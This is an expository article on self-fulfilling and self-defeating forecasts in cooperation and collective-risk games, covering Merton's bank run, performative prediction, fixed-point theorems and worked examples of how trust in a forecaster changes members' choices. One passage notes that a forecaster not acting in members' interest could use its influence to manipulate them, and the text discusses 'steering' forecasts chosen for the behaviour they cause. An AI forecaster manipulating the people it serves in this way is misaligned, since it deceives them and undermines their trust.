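# Self-fulfilling forecasts and trust in the forecaster in cooperation and public-goods games

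## Social dilemmas and forecasts that affect what they forecast

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because people respond to it, and a self-defeating forecast fails for the same reason. Both can arise wherever people hear a forecast of their own behaviour and have some reason to act on it. An election poll may change how people vote, and a forecast of an epidemic may change how many of them stay at home. These forecasts are of particular interest in groups whose members must each decide whether to pay for something that benefits all of them, since a member may want to know what the others will do before deciding. Economists have written about such forecasts since the 1920s, sociologists and philosophers since the mid-twentieth century, and machine-learning researchers since 2020. The account of the groups comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on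 other people's choices.

### Social dilemmas and public goods

In a social dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone would do better if nobody acted selfishly. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) gives pollution and the use of all available energy as examples. In game theory, a person who gives something up for the group "cooperates", and a person who does not "defects".

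The standard laboratory version is the linear public-goods game. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) describes its rules. Each cooperator puts a fixed amount into a common pool, and defectors put in nothing. The organiser multiplies the total by some factor and divides it equally among all the players, defectors included.

*Public Goods with punishment*, a sheet of instructions for players, includes an example that can be understood without the game's later punishment stage. Five players start with 20 points each. Three of them put 10 points each into a pool, and every player receives half of the 30-point total. The three who gave end with 25 points, and the two who gave nothing end with 35. A player gets back half a point for each point given, and so loses half a point however much the others give. But the five players together receive two and a half points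 for each point given. If all five gave everything, each would end with 50 points, compared with 20 if nobody gave.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own choice. If players care only about their own points, the linear game has one equilibrium, in which nobody gives. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* therefore treats the public-goods game as a prisoners' dilemma with more than two players. In experiments, however, people often begin by giving a third to a half of what they have, and give less as the rounds go by.

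A forecast of the others' contributions does not help a self-interested player of this game, because giving nothing pays best whatever the others give. A forecast can change such a player's choice only in games where the best choice depends on what the others do.

### The collective-risk dilemma

The collective-risk dilemma meets that condition. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced this game in 2008 as a laboratory model of climate change. A group avoids a likely loss only if enough of its members pay a cost. In the linear game, every contribution adds a little to a shared gain. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* explains that players in the collective-risk dilemma instead try to prevent a shared loss, and that the danger disappears once their contributions reach a target.

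*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified version with one yes-or-no choice per round. Each of the M members of a group starts with an endowment B. Cooperating costs cB, a share c of the endowment. The group succeeds if at least m members cooperate, where m is the required share T times M, rounded up to a whole number. If fewer than m cooperate, a disaster strikes with probability r and everyone loses the endowment. Cooperators pay their cost whether or not the group succeeds.

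Suppose that six members hold 100 points each, with T = 0.5, c = 0.2 and r = 0.4. The required number is then three. The payoffs for a group that falls short are averaged over the outcomes with and without a disaster.

| | At least m cooperate | Fewer than m cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | B = 100 | (1 − r)B = 60 |
| Cooperator | (1 − c)B = 80 | (1 − r − c)B = 40 |

The group is in equilibrium when either nobody or exactly three members cooperate, because no member can then gain by switching. If nobody cooperates, a member who switched would give up 20 points and drop from 60 to 40, since the group would still be two cooperators short. If exactly three cooperate, any one of them who stopped would save 20 points but make the group fail, and would drop from 80 to 60. The three defectors already have 100 and would only lose by joining in. No other number of cooperators is an equilibrium.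 With one or two, the group fails anyway, and each cooperator could save 20 points by stopping. With four or more, any one cooperator could stop and go from 80 to 100, because the group would still succeed.

So a single group has two kinds of equilibrium, leaving aside those in which some members choose at random: nobody cooperates, or exactly m members do. This requires the cost share c to be smaller than the risk r, and the required number m to be greater than one. A cooperator whose contribution is needed for success keeps (1 − c)B by cooperating and expects (1 − r)B by defecting, so if c were larger than r, nobody would cooperate. If m were one, a member of a group with no cooperators would gain by cooperating, so universal defection would not be an equilibrium.

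Game theorists call a member pivotal when that member's cooperation decides whether the group reaches the required number. Only a pivotal member gains by cooperating. The collective-risk dilemma is therefore largely a coordination problem and not strictly a social dilemma in Dawes's sense, which requires defection to be best in every case. The six members together earn 540 points in the good equilibrium and 360 in the bad one, and every member is better off in the good one, including the three who cooperate. But there are twenty ways to pick three cooperators out of six, every member would rather be one of the three who defect, and members can't tell from the payoffs which three should cooperate.

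Milinski and colleagues tested how people cope with this in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Groups of six played ten rounds, and each player started with €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund every round. If the fund reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had not contributed, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the players lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the game. Most groups missed the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated the 90 per cent version as its baseline. Even at a 90 per cent risk, only about half of the groups succeeded.

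An equal share of the target is €20 per person, half of the starting money, so c is in effect 0.5. A player who gives €20 in a successful group keeps the other €20 for certain. A player who gives nothing in a failing group keeps an average of €36 when the risk is 10 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €4 when it is 90 per cent. Failure was therefore the sensible result at the lowest risk, but at the highest risk the groups that failed lost most of what they could have had.

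Góis and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that groups do not reach the better equilibrium spontaneously. About half of the high-risk groups did reach the target, so it would be more accurate to say that groups do not reach that equilibrium reliably. The experiment also differs from the one-round model in ways that matter for the comparison. Players could adjust over ten rounds and could contribute part of the full amount, so a group in which most people paid something could still end a few euros short. There was also no forecaster to announce what the members of a group would do.

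### Merton's bank and a traffic jam

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) named the concept and defined it as a false account of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His main illustration is an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound and could pay out a good part of its deposits at short notice. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queues alarm other depositors, and within two days the bank has failed, although it would have survived for years without the rumour. Merton contrasts this with a prediction of the return of Halley's comet, which has no influence on the comet's orbit. He called the result of a self-fulfilling prophecy "a reign of error", because the prophet can point to the collapse as proof of having been right from the start.

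Merton's definition requires the forecast to be false at first. Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds that at least some of the people involved must not understand how their own belief helped produce the result. Neither condition fits the collective-risk dilemma well. A forecast that nobody will cooperate need not have been false, since the group might have failed anyway. A member may also understand that the forecast works only because the others believe it, and still have good reason to act on it. Exact models therefore use a less demanding definition, under which a forecast is self-fulfilling if it equals the behaviour it causes.

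Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, proposes a restriction that suits group games better, requiring that people react to a belief the forecast gave them. He imagines a scientist who predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear, and is right only because newspapers report the prediction. Harel excludes this case because the editors ran the story thinking readers would like it, and none of them needed to believe the number. The collective-risk dilemma fits his restriction, since a forecast there has its effect through what members come to believe about each other.

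Merton mentioned the self-defeating case in a footnote, under the name "suicidal prophecy", and left it aside. A traffic warning is a likely real example. In October 1998 TrafficMaster, which measured congestion with a network of sensors, warned through the British press of a very bad jam on the coming Friday. The jam did not happen as forecast, according to Commercial Motor's *Warnings prevent Friday's jam* (1998). Congestion was unusually heavy on Thursday and early on Friday, and Friday's peak came at 5 pm instead of the expected 7.30. A company spokeswoman credited the publicity, but added that flooding might have kept some people at home. The earlier traffic suggests that drivers changed their plans, because people staying at home would not explain it. However, nobody could observe the same Friday without the warning, and the company had an interest in explaining its failed forecast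 this way. Biggs similarly argues that the existence of self-fulfilling prophecies is very hard to demonstrate from evidence.

A depositor has more reason to withdraw from the bank when others withdraw, whereas a driver has less reason to take a road when others take it. The collective-risk dilemma contains both patterns. In the group of six, a member who fully believes that nobody else will cooperate has no reason to cooperate, so that forecast fulfils itself. A member who fully believes that all the others will cooperate has no reason to cooperate either, because five cooperators are more than enough, so nobody would cooperate if the whole group believed a forecast of universal cooperation.

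### Performative prediction

Machine learning researchers usually call a forecast that changes the data it predicts "performative prediction", a term Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the adjective to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence, such as "I apologize", that a speaker uses to perform an act rather than just describe one.

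In performative prediction, the source of new data depends on the model in use, whereas most machine learning relies on the assumption that new data will come from the same source as the data used to fit the model. A function called the distribution map assigns to each model the data that will arise once people act on its output. For example, a navigation service can estimate travel times correctly at six o'clock and be wrong at half past because its users have all taken the fastest route. The usual remedy is to refit the model each time the data change.

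*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives hospital examples of both self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts. If a model predicts that a patient has a high risk of readmission, staff may arrange extra care that keeps the patient out of hospital, and the forecast fails. If a model predicts a high risk of death, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. In a group game, unlike in these examples, the people who respond to the forecast are also the people it describes.

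Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem of forecasts that affect their own outcomes back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with authority necessarily invalidates itself, because it causes economic activity that alters the outcome. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied with theorems on when a correct public forecast exists. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also point out that such a forecaster can reduce its errors either by learning how people behave now or by "steering", which means choosing a forecast for the behaviour it will cause.

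Most work on performative prediction treats the people concerned as independent of one another. A loan applicant tries to improve a credit score without regard to what other applicants do. Góis and colleagues drop this assumption by placing the forecaster in a collective-risk dilemma, where the forecast affects members' payoffs only by changing what the group does. A forecaster can therefore be perfectly accurate even when the group fails, so welfare, the sum of the members' payoffs, has to be measured as well as accuracy. Góis and colleagues also give the members a memory, so their response to the same model depends on how much they have come to trust the forecaster, whereas in the basic theory it is always the same.

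In each round of their model, the forecaster announces a forecast, ŷ, which gives the probability that each member will cooperate. Each member also has their own expectation, α, which is the probability of cooperation they would assign to each other member without the forecaster. The member's trust weight, τ, is the probability they assign to the forecast, rather than their own expectation, being the right account of the others. The member uses ŷ, α and τ to estimate the chance that exactly m − 1 others will cooperate, which would make the member pivotal, and cooperates if that chance is large enough to justify the cost. The members' choices determine whether the group succeeds and what each member earns. Each member then sees what the others did. τ rises if the forecast gave that behaviour a higher probability than the member's own expectation did, and falls if it gave a lower one. The new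 τ determines how strongly the next forecast will affect the member's choice.

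## How a partly trusted forecast changes a member's choice

In the collective-risk dilemma, each member chooses before seeing what the others do. Góis and colleagues assume that members choose whichever option has the higher expected payoff, and from this they derive how much a partly trusted forecast can change a member's choice.

### The chance of being pivotal

A member is pivotal when exactly m − 1 others cooperate. Cooperating then costs cB but removes a risk r of losing the endowment B, so the member gains (r − c)B on average. Otherwise, a member who cooperates loses cB. In the earlier group of six, which needs three cooperators, the gain and the loss are both 20 points.

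Let p be the probability of being pivotal. The expected gain from cooperating is

p(r − c)B − (1 − p)cB = (pr − c)B.

This is positive when p is greater than c/r. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost to the risk, not on the size of the endowment. In the group of six, c/r is 0.5, so members cooperate only if they think they are more likely than not to be pivotal.

To work out p, a member needs a probability of cooperation for each of the others. Let g be the probability that exactly m − 1 of them cooperate. In a group of three with m = 2, g is the probability that exactly one of the two others cooperates. If they cooperate independently with probabilities a and b, then g = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). In larger groups, g is the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations with exactly m − 1 cooperators.

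The forecast ŷ and the member's own expectation α each give a value of g. The member considers the forecast to be the right account with probability τ, the trust weight. The chance of being pivotal is therefore g(ŷ) with probability τ and g(α) with probability 1 − τ, and the member cooperates if

τ·g(ŷ) + (1 − τ)·g(α) > c/r.

Suppose Ines, Tom and Ravi form a group of three that needs two cooperators. Let B = 100, c = 0.3 and r = 0.5, so that c/r is 0.6. Ines thinks Tom and Ravi will each cooperate with probability 0.8, so she puts the chance that exactly one of them cooperates at 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. This is well below 0.6, so without a forecaster Ines would defect.

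The forecaster now announces that Tom will cooperate and Ravi will defect. If the forecast is right, Ines is certain to be pivotal. With a trust weight of 0.5, her overall chance of being pivotal is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.66, and she cooperates. Her expected gain is only 3 points, because she has a 66 per cent chance of gaining 20 and a 34 per cent chance of losing 30.

As a member's trust rises from 0 to 1, their chance of being pivotal changes linearly from g(α) to g(ŷ). Ines starts to cooperate when her trust passes about 0.41. A forecast can change a member's choice only if g(α) and g(ŷ) lie on opposite sides of c/r. If both are below c/r, the member defects at any level of trust.

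Some forecasts can't give Ines enough reason to cooperate, even if she trusts them completely. If the forecaster gives Tom and Ravi the same probability of cooperating, her chance of being pivotal is at most 0.5, below the 0.6 she needs to cooperate. Similarly, in the group of six, if all five others cooperate with the same probability, a member's chance of being pivotal is at most 0.35, reached when that probability is 0.4, but cooperating requires a chance above 0.5.

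A forecast that names three cooperators works much better in the group of six because it settles which three should cooperate. Each of the three hears that exactly two others will cooperate, and so would certainly be pivotal if the forecast were right. If their own estimate is that each other member cooperates with probability 0.8, they cooperate once their trust in the forecast passes about 0.47. The other three hear that three people will cooperate without them, so they defect.

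Góis and colleagues found a related limit when they trained neural networks to make forecasts that promote cooperation. One type, a graph neural network, failed to promote cooperation when used alone. It has to give the same forecast for members in identical positions, and the researchers point out that some groups need one of two such members to cooperate and the other to defect.

### Mixing two accounts and averaging two numbers

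Ines might instead average the forecast with her own expectation before working out her chance of being pivotal. The forecast gives a probability of cooperating of 1 for Tom and 0 for Ravi, and her own expectation is 0.8 for each. With trust of 0.5, the averages are 0.9 for Tom and 0.4 for Ravi. The chance that exactly one of them cooperates is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. This is just below 0.6, so Ines defects.

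The two methods start from the same beliefs and the same level of trust. The table shows the probability of each outcome under both.

| What Tom and Ravi do | If the forecast is right | If Ines's own expectation is right | Mixing the two accounts | Averaging first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Tom cooperates | 1 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Only Ravi cooperates | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Both cooperate | 0 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
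| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Whether Ines mixes the two accounts or averages their probabilities, Tom cooperates with probability 0.9 and Ravi with probability 0.4. But only mixing makes Tom's probability depend on what Ravi does. If Ravi cooperates, the forecast was wrong, so Ines's own expectation is the right one and Tom's probability is 0.8. If Ravi defects, the forecast is more likely to be right, and Tom's probability rises to 0.97. Averaging leaves it at 0.9 in both cases, and therefore gives too little weight to the outcomes in which exactly one of them cooperates, where Ines is pivotal.

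In other cases averaging makes a member too willing to cooperate. Suppose Ines is sure that both others will cooperate, while the forecast is that neither will, and she gives each account a probability of one half. She is not pivotal under either account, because the group either succeeds without her or fails whatever she does. Mixing therefore gives her no chance of being pivotal, and she defects. Averaging gives each of the others a 0.5 probability of cooperating, and so gives her an even chance of being pivotal.

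In a group of three with m = 2, the chance of being pivotal under mixing minus the chance under averaging is

−2τ(1 − τ)(ŷ₁ − α)(ŷ₂ − α),

where ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the forecasts for the two others. Averaging gives too low a chance if the forecast is above the member's own expectation for one person and below it for the other. It gives too high a chance if the forecast is above it for both or below it for both.

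Averaging is reasonable in some other settings. *Steering the aggregative behavior of noncooperative agents* (Shakarami, Cherukuri and Monshizadeh, 2020) models electric-car owners who decide how much to charge before they know the price of electricity. A regulator broadcasts a price prediction, and each owner averages it with their own prediction, weighting the regulator's by trust. If an owner expects 20 cents, the regulator announces 10 and trust is 0.5, the owner acts as if the price were 15. An owner who instead gave each price a 50% chance of being right would charge the same amount, because the bill is price times quantity, so the expected bill for any quantity depends only on the average price.

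In the collective-risk dilemma, by contrast, a member needs to know the chance that a specific number of others will cooperate. The average number isn't enough. In a group of three, an average of one other cooperator could mean that exactly one of the other two always cooperates, or that both cooperate half the time and neither does the rest of the time. The average is enough only in a group of two, where there is just one other person to predict.

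### Three kinds of response to an optimistic forecast

How a member responds to a forecast also depends on the game and on what the member cares about. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) offers a way to compare games by listing what a player would gain by switching from defection to cooperation for each possible number of other cooperators. The paper is about evolution, in which strategies that earn more become more common, but the same list shows when a forecast could matter to a selfish player.

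In the linear public-goods game, a selfish player loses the same amount by contributing no matter how many others contribute, so a forecast doesn't change their choice, however much they trust it.

Many people play this game as conditional cooperators rather than selfishly, contributing more when others contribute more. Fischbacher, Gaechter and Fehr found this pattern in about half of the participants in a public-goods experiment. A higher forecast makes these people more willing to cooperate. Someone who simply matches the average contribution they expect from the others can average the forecast with their own expectation without making the error Ines would make.

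In threshold games, such as the collective-risk dilemma, a player gains from switching to cooperation only if they are pivotal, meaning that the group reaches the threshold with their contribution but not without it. If the forecast gives everyone the same probability of cooperating, a player's chance of being pivotal rises and then falls as that probability goes from 0 to 1. The peak is at (m − 1)/(M − 1), where m is the required number of cooperators, M is the group size, and 1 < m < M. Selfish players therefore do not cooperate when they expect too few others to cooperate, or enough others to succeed without them.

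One forecast can therefore have three different effects. Suppose each member of a group of three has a trust weight of 0.5 and their own expectation is also 0.5, and the forecaster announces that everyone will cooperate. In the linear game, each member has 20 points and can give all or none of them, and every point given returns half a point to each member. The conditional cooperators in this example give if they expect at least 60 per cent of the others to give. The threshold game requires two cooperators and has B = 100, c = 0.2 and r = 0.5, so c/r is 0.4.

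| Members | Without the forecast | With the forecast | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, linear game | Giving loses 10 points; all defect | Giving loses 10 points; all defect | None |
| Conditional cooperators, linear game | Expect 50% of the others to give; all defect | Expect 75% of the others to give; all cooperate | Each ends with 30 points instead of 20 |
| Selfish, threshold game | Chance of being pivotal is 0.5; all cooperate | Chance of being pivotal is 0.25; all defect | Each expects 50 points instead of 80 |

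The forecast comes true among the conditional cooperators. In the threshold game, the forecast prevents cooperation that would otherwise have happened, because each member assigns a probability of one half to an account in which the group succeeds without them.

Under the rule of Góis and colleagues, a forecast of universal cooperation can only lower a selfish member's chance of being pivotal, or leave it at zero, whenever the group needs fewer than all of its members. Half-trusted optimism therefore does not help even a pessimistic group. In a group of three that needs two cooperators, a member might expect neither of the others to cooperate but half-trust a forecast that both will. The member's chance of being pivotal stays at zero, because the member is not pivotal whether the expectation or the forecast is right. If the member averaged the two predictions instead, the member would give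 each of the others a 0.5 probability of cooperating, and the chance of being pivotal would be 0.5.

The effect reverses if the same threshold game requires all three members to cooperate, because a member is then pivotal only if both others cooperate. Without the forecast, the chance of this is 0.25, and all three defect. The forecast raises it to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and all three cooperate. Peña and colleagues compare games of this kind to the stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag only if they all take part. If one cooperator is enough, however, a member is pivotal only when nobody else cooperates, so the forecast that persuades selfish members to cooperate is that nobody will. All three would then cooperate, although only one needed to.

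Refunding contributions when the group fails also changes which forecasts can persuade a member to cooperate. Palfrey and Rosenthal showed in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (1984) that an equilibrium with exactly the required number of contributors exists with or without a refund. But suppose that a member of the group of six fully trusts a forecast that each of the others will cooperate with probability 0.4. If the member cooperates, there is a 35 per cent chance of being pivotal and gaining 20 points, and a 32 per cent chance of losing 20 because at least three others cooperate anyway. In the remaining 34 per cent of cases, too few others cooperate and the group fails either way. The member would lose another 20 points in those cases without a refund, and so defects, but would lose nothing with one, and so cooperates.

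Refunds do not prevent the defection that an overly optimistic forecast causes. If each of the others is forecast to cooperate with probability 0.8, the chance that at least three of them cooperate is 94 per cent, and the member defects with or without a refund.

### What the rule leaves out

A pivotal cooperator saves everyone in the group from the risk of disaster, but members in this model care only about their own payoffs, so they count only their own share of that benefit. A member who wanted to maximise welfare would cooperate whenever the chance of being pivotal exceeded c/(Mr), which is 0.2 for Ines. If Ines were such a member, she would cooperate on her own expectation alone, since it already gives her a 0.32 chance of being pivotal.

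The rule also treats each member's expectation as fixed. If Ines doubts the forecast, she falls back on her belief that Tom and Ravi will each cooperate with probability 0.8. But Tom and Ravi have heard the forecast too, and it may have changed their plans even if the forecaster had no good reason for it. A more sophisticated member would try to predict how the others will respond, knowing that they may be doing the same.

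Members also do not consider why the forecaster chose a particular forecast. In *Mixing Expert Opinion*, Weatherson argues that people who learn an expert's opinion should aim to update on the evidence behind it. By that standard, Ines should care whether the forecaster asked Tom and Ravi about their plans or predicted one cooperator and one defector to persuade her to cooperate. In the second case, the forecast would not be evidence of what Tom and Ravi had intended to do, but it could still be worth following if they were likely to follow it themselves. Under the rule, Ines makes the same choice in both cases if her trust is the same.

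In the model of Shakarami and colleagues, the regulator may announce a price that differs from the one it expects, in order to change how much car owners charge their vehicles. The owners respond only to the size of past errors, not to the reasons for them, and their trust grows as long as the errors stay within their tolerance. Góis and colleagues likewise tie trust only to past accuracy. They acknowledge that a forecaster that did not act in the members' interest could use its influence to manipulate them, but they do not model this possibility.

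## When a forecast makes itself true

A forecaster may know what a group would do without a forecast, but announcing that prediction can make it wrong because the members may react to it. In 1954 economists asked whether a published forecast can ever be right when people respond to it.

### The fixed-point argument

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private forecasts, which have no effect on events, from public forecasts, which may change them. Morgenstern doubted public forecasts because he saw an infinite regress in them. If the forecaster corrects a forecast to allow for people's reaction, people react to the corrected forecast, which then needs correcting too.

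Grunberg and Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election polls, both replied that a forecaster only needs to find a forecast that equals its own result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the argument with a drawing of a square. The forecast runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom, and the outcome it causes runs from 0 to 1 up the side. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve showing the outcome of each forecast starts on the left edge, where no point is below the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, where no point is above it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true after publication.

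Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that a forecast ŷ causes. The difference R(ŷ) − ŷ is at least zero when ŷ is 0 and at most zero when ŷ is 1. If R is continuous, the difference equals zero at some forecast from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to several numbers at once, such as the vote shares of several parties.

Suppose 60 per cent of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a forecast. The candidate loses 1.5 percentage points to the underdog for every point the forecast is above 50, and gains 1.5 for every point it is below 50. A forecast of 60 per cent then produces a result of 45. If the forecaster announces 45 instead, the result is 67.5, and a forecast of 67.5 produces about 34. Each correction makes the error larger, but a forecast of 54 per cent produces a result of exactly 54.

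In discussing the theorem, the philosopher Roger Buck had argued that a correct public forecast is possible provided that the corrected forecasts converge on some value. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that this was a tempting mistake about what they had proved. As the poll example shows, an accurate forecast can exist even when repeated correction leads away from it.

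In a passage that Rochberg (1967) quotes at length in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, Grunberg and Modigliani limit their theorem to the claim that a correct public forecast is possible if a correct private one is. They say they do not address whether private forecasts can be correct. They also describe continuity and bounded variables as sufficient but not necessary conditions. To find the forecast by their method, the forecaster must know the whole response curve, including how far people will believe the forecast.

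### Jumps and informative forecasts

Critics have objected that the argument treats people's choices as continuous quantities. The mathematician John Barrow wrote in a letter to Times Higher Education that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices" (Barrow 1998, *In short*). He was answering Steven Durlauf, a reviewer who had said that this criticism of Simon missed the point.

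The objection matters little in a large electorate. If one more vote in the forecast never changes the result by more than one vote, some whole-number forecast is within one vote of the result it produces. When voters change their minds at different forecast values, the result changes almost continuously with the forecast.

In a small group the objection can be decisive. Suppose three members need only one cooperator, c/r is 0.25, and the forecaster has to announce the same probability of cooperating, ŷ, for everyone. Members who fully trust the forecast each expect to be pivotal with probability (1 − ŷ)², the chance that neither of the others cooperates. If ŷ is below 0.5, this chance is greater than 0.25 and all three cooperate. If ŷ is 0.5 or more, all three defect. The cooperation rate jumps from 1 to 0 without ever equaling ŷ, so no common forecast is accurate.

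The forecaster in this example could solve the problem by naming one member as the only cooperator. That member would certainly be pivotal, and the other two would see no need to contribute. Randomising the forecast is another way to deal with jumps. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an efficient method for finding randomised forecasts that are right on average.

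*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* makes the more general objection that Simon's proof depends on assumptions about society rather than on mathematics. The proof does assume that people's reactions are continuous, which is a claim about people, but Grunberg and Modigliani thought that the real world normally meets their conditions. In *Predictability and Reflexivity*, Grunberg (1986) still held that at least one correct public forecast exists in most cases where forecasts can defeat themselves.

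In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modeled trade under uncertainty and found that, even in well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

A much simpler market shows how using more data can cause problems. Suppose wet and dry years are equally common, and farmers cannot tell which is coming. Grain then sells for 10 in wet years and 14 in dry ones. If farmers knew which kind of year to expect, they would adjust their planting, and the price would be 12 in both. A forecaster who knows the kind of year and announces different prices for wet and dry years reveals it to farmers, so the price is always 12 and at least one of the forecasts is wrong. If the forecaster announces the same price every year, farmers learn nothing and prices go back to 10 and 14. The forecaster can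 be right on average by ignoring the data and always announcing 12.

### Hermits and trackers

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, asks what happens if forecasters do not know how far people will believe them. In the model, a very large number of people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run. After each round, people revise their expectations based on what happened.

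If the group contains enough hermits, these revisions normally bring it back to a level of cooperation that depends only on people's incentives. A forecaster who announces this level is eventually right even if people only partly believe the forecast. When hermits and trackers are equally numerous, their reactions cancel out and the group reaches this level after one round of revision. However, a group made up entirely of hermits who correct their entire last error each time will swing back and forth indefinitely once disturbed.

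In a group of only trackers, by contrast, any level of cooperation can sustain itself, and a forecast comes true if everyone fully believes it. Palacio-Vera concludes that a public forecast cannot be correct in such a group if people only partly believe it. In the paper's example, a forecaster announces that 7/8 of the group will cooperate, knowing that the true figure will be half the announced one. The forecaster's private forecast of 7/16 is therefore correct, even though the public one is wrong.

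This conclusion is too strong. If the cooperation rate is always half the forecast rate, a public forecast that nobody will cooperate is accurate, as the 1954 argument implies. Partial belief reduces the number of forecasts that can come true, but it does not rule them all out.

Palacio-Vera's model also leaves out thresholds. In the collective-risk dilemma, a selfish member is a hermit if only one person has to cooperate and a tracker if everyone does. If the required number is in between, the member acts like a tracker when the forecast for everyone is low and like a hermit when it is high.

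### How trust changes the number of accurate forecasts

A public-goods game with less extreme trackers shows how the accurate forecast depends on trust. Each member has 20 points and gives 4 points plus 0.8 times the average gift they expect from the others. Their own expectation is 10 points. The forecast ŷ is here an average gift rather than a probability, and a member with trust weight τ expects τŷ + (1 − τ) × 10. Because the response is a straight line, averaging the two numbers in this way causes no error. Each member therefore gives

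4 + 0.8[τŷ + (1 − τ) × 10] = 12 − 8τ + 0.8τŷ.

The forecast is accurate if this amount equals ŷ, which happens at

ŷ = (12 − 8τ)/(1 − 0.8τ).

If the members have no trust in the forecaster, they give 12 points and the accurate forecast is 12. If their trust is 0.5, they respond to a forecast of 12 by giving 12.8, so a forecast that would have been correct if kept private is too low once it is announced. The accurate public forecast is about 13.3. With full trust it is 20, and the members give everything they have.

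At each level of trust, only one forecast is accurate. Raising the forecast by one point raises gifts by only 0.8τ points, so the line of outcomes is always flatter than the diagonal, where gifts equal the forecast, and crosses it once. More generally, there is a single accurate forecast if trust times responsiveness is below 1, where responsiveness is the number of extra points a member gives for each extra point they expect from others.

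A group that responds more strongly to expectations can have several self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose the members instead give 1.5 times the gift they expect, minus 5 points, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 20. Their own expectation is again 10 points.

| Trust weight | Accurate forecasts, responsiveness 0.8 | Accurate forecasts, responsiveness 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 |
| 0.5 | about 13.3 | 10 |
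| 1 | 20 | 0, 10 and 20 |

In the second group, the number of accurate forecasts rises from one to three when trust passes two thirds. A fully trusted forecaster can be exactly right by announcing that members will give nothing, half of their points or all of them. The members are much better off when they all give everything, but a forecaster who aims only to be accurate has no reason to choose that forecast.

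Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar condition for machine-learning models. If changing the model has a small enough effect on the data, exactly one model is the best fit to the data it causes, and repeated retraining leads to it.

Which forecast comes true does not always depend on trust, however. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) includes a model in which the probability of an event moves part of the way from its original value towards the forecast. If the original probability is 30 per cent and it moves halfway, a forecast of 50 per cent raises it to 40. Only a forecast of 30 per cent is accurate, unless the probability moves all the way to the forecast, in which case every forecast is accurate. In the gift example, the accurate forecast depends on trust because the members' own expectation is wrong. They expect 10 points from each other but would give 12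 without a forecast, and the accurate forecast changes as they rely less on their mistaken expectation.

### Yes-or-no forecasts and Nash equilibrium

In the collective-risk dilemma, each member either cooperates or does not. To find which forecasts fulfil themselves in this game, Góis and colleagues first assume that members trust the forecaster completely and that the forecaster predicts only whether each member will cooperate.

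Each member then chooses the best response to the actions forecast for the others. The forecast comes true if every member's best response matches the action forecast for that member. This is also the condition for a Nash equilibrium, so with full trust and no ties, a yes-or-no forecast is self-fulfilling exactly when it describes one. Ties matter because an indifferent member could choose either action, whatever the forecast. They do not arise here as long as cooperating costs something and c is below r.

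Ines, Tom and Ravi are again a single group that needs two cooperators, with B = 100, c = 0.3 and r = 0.5. All three now fully trust the forecaster, so each cooperates only if the forecaster predicts that exactly one of the other two will.

| Forecast cooperators | Actual cooperators | Members forecast correctly | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | 3 | 150 |
| Tom | Ines and Ravi | 0 | 240 |
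| Tom and Ines | Tom and Ines | 3 | 240 |
| All three | Nobody | 0 | 150 |

Forecasts of zero and two cooperators are thus self-fulfilling. A forecast of one leads to two cooperators, and a forecast of three leads to zero, so both are self-defeating.

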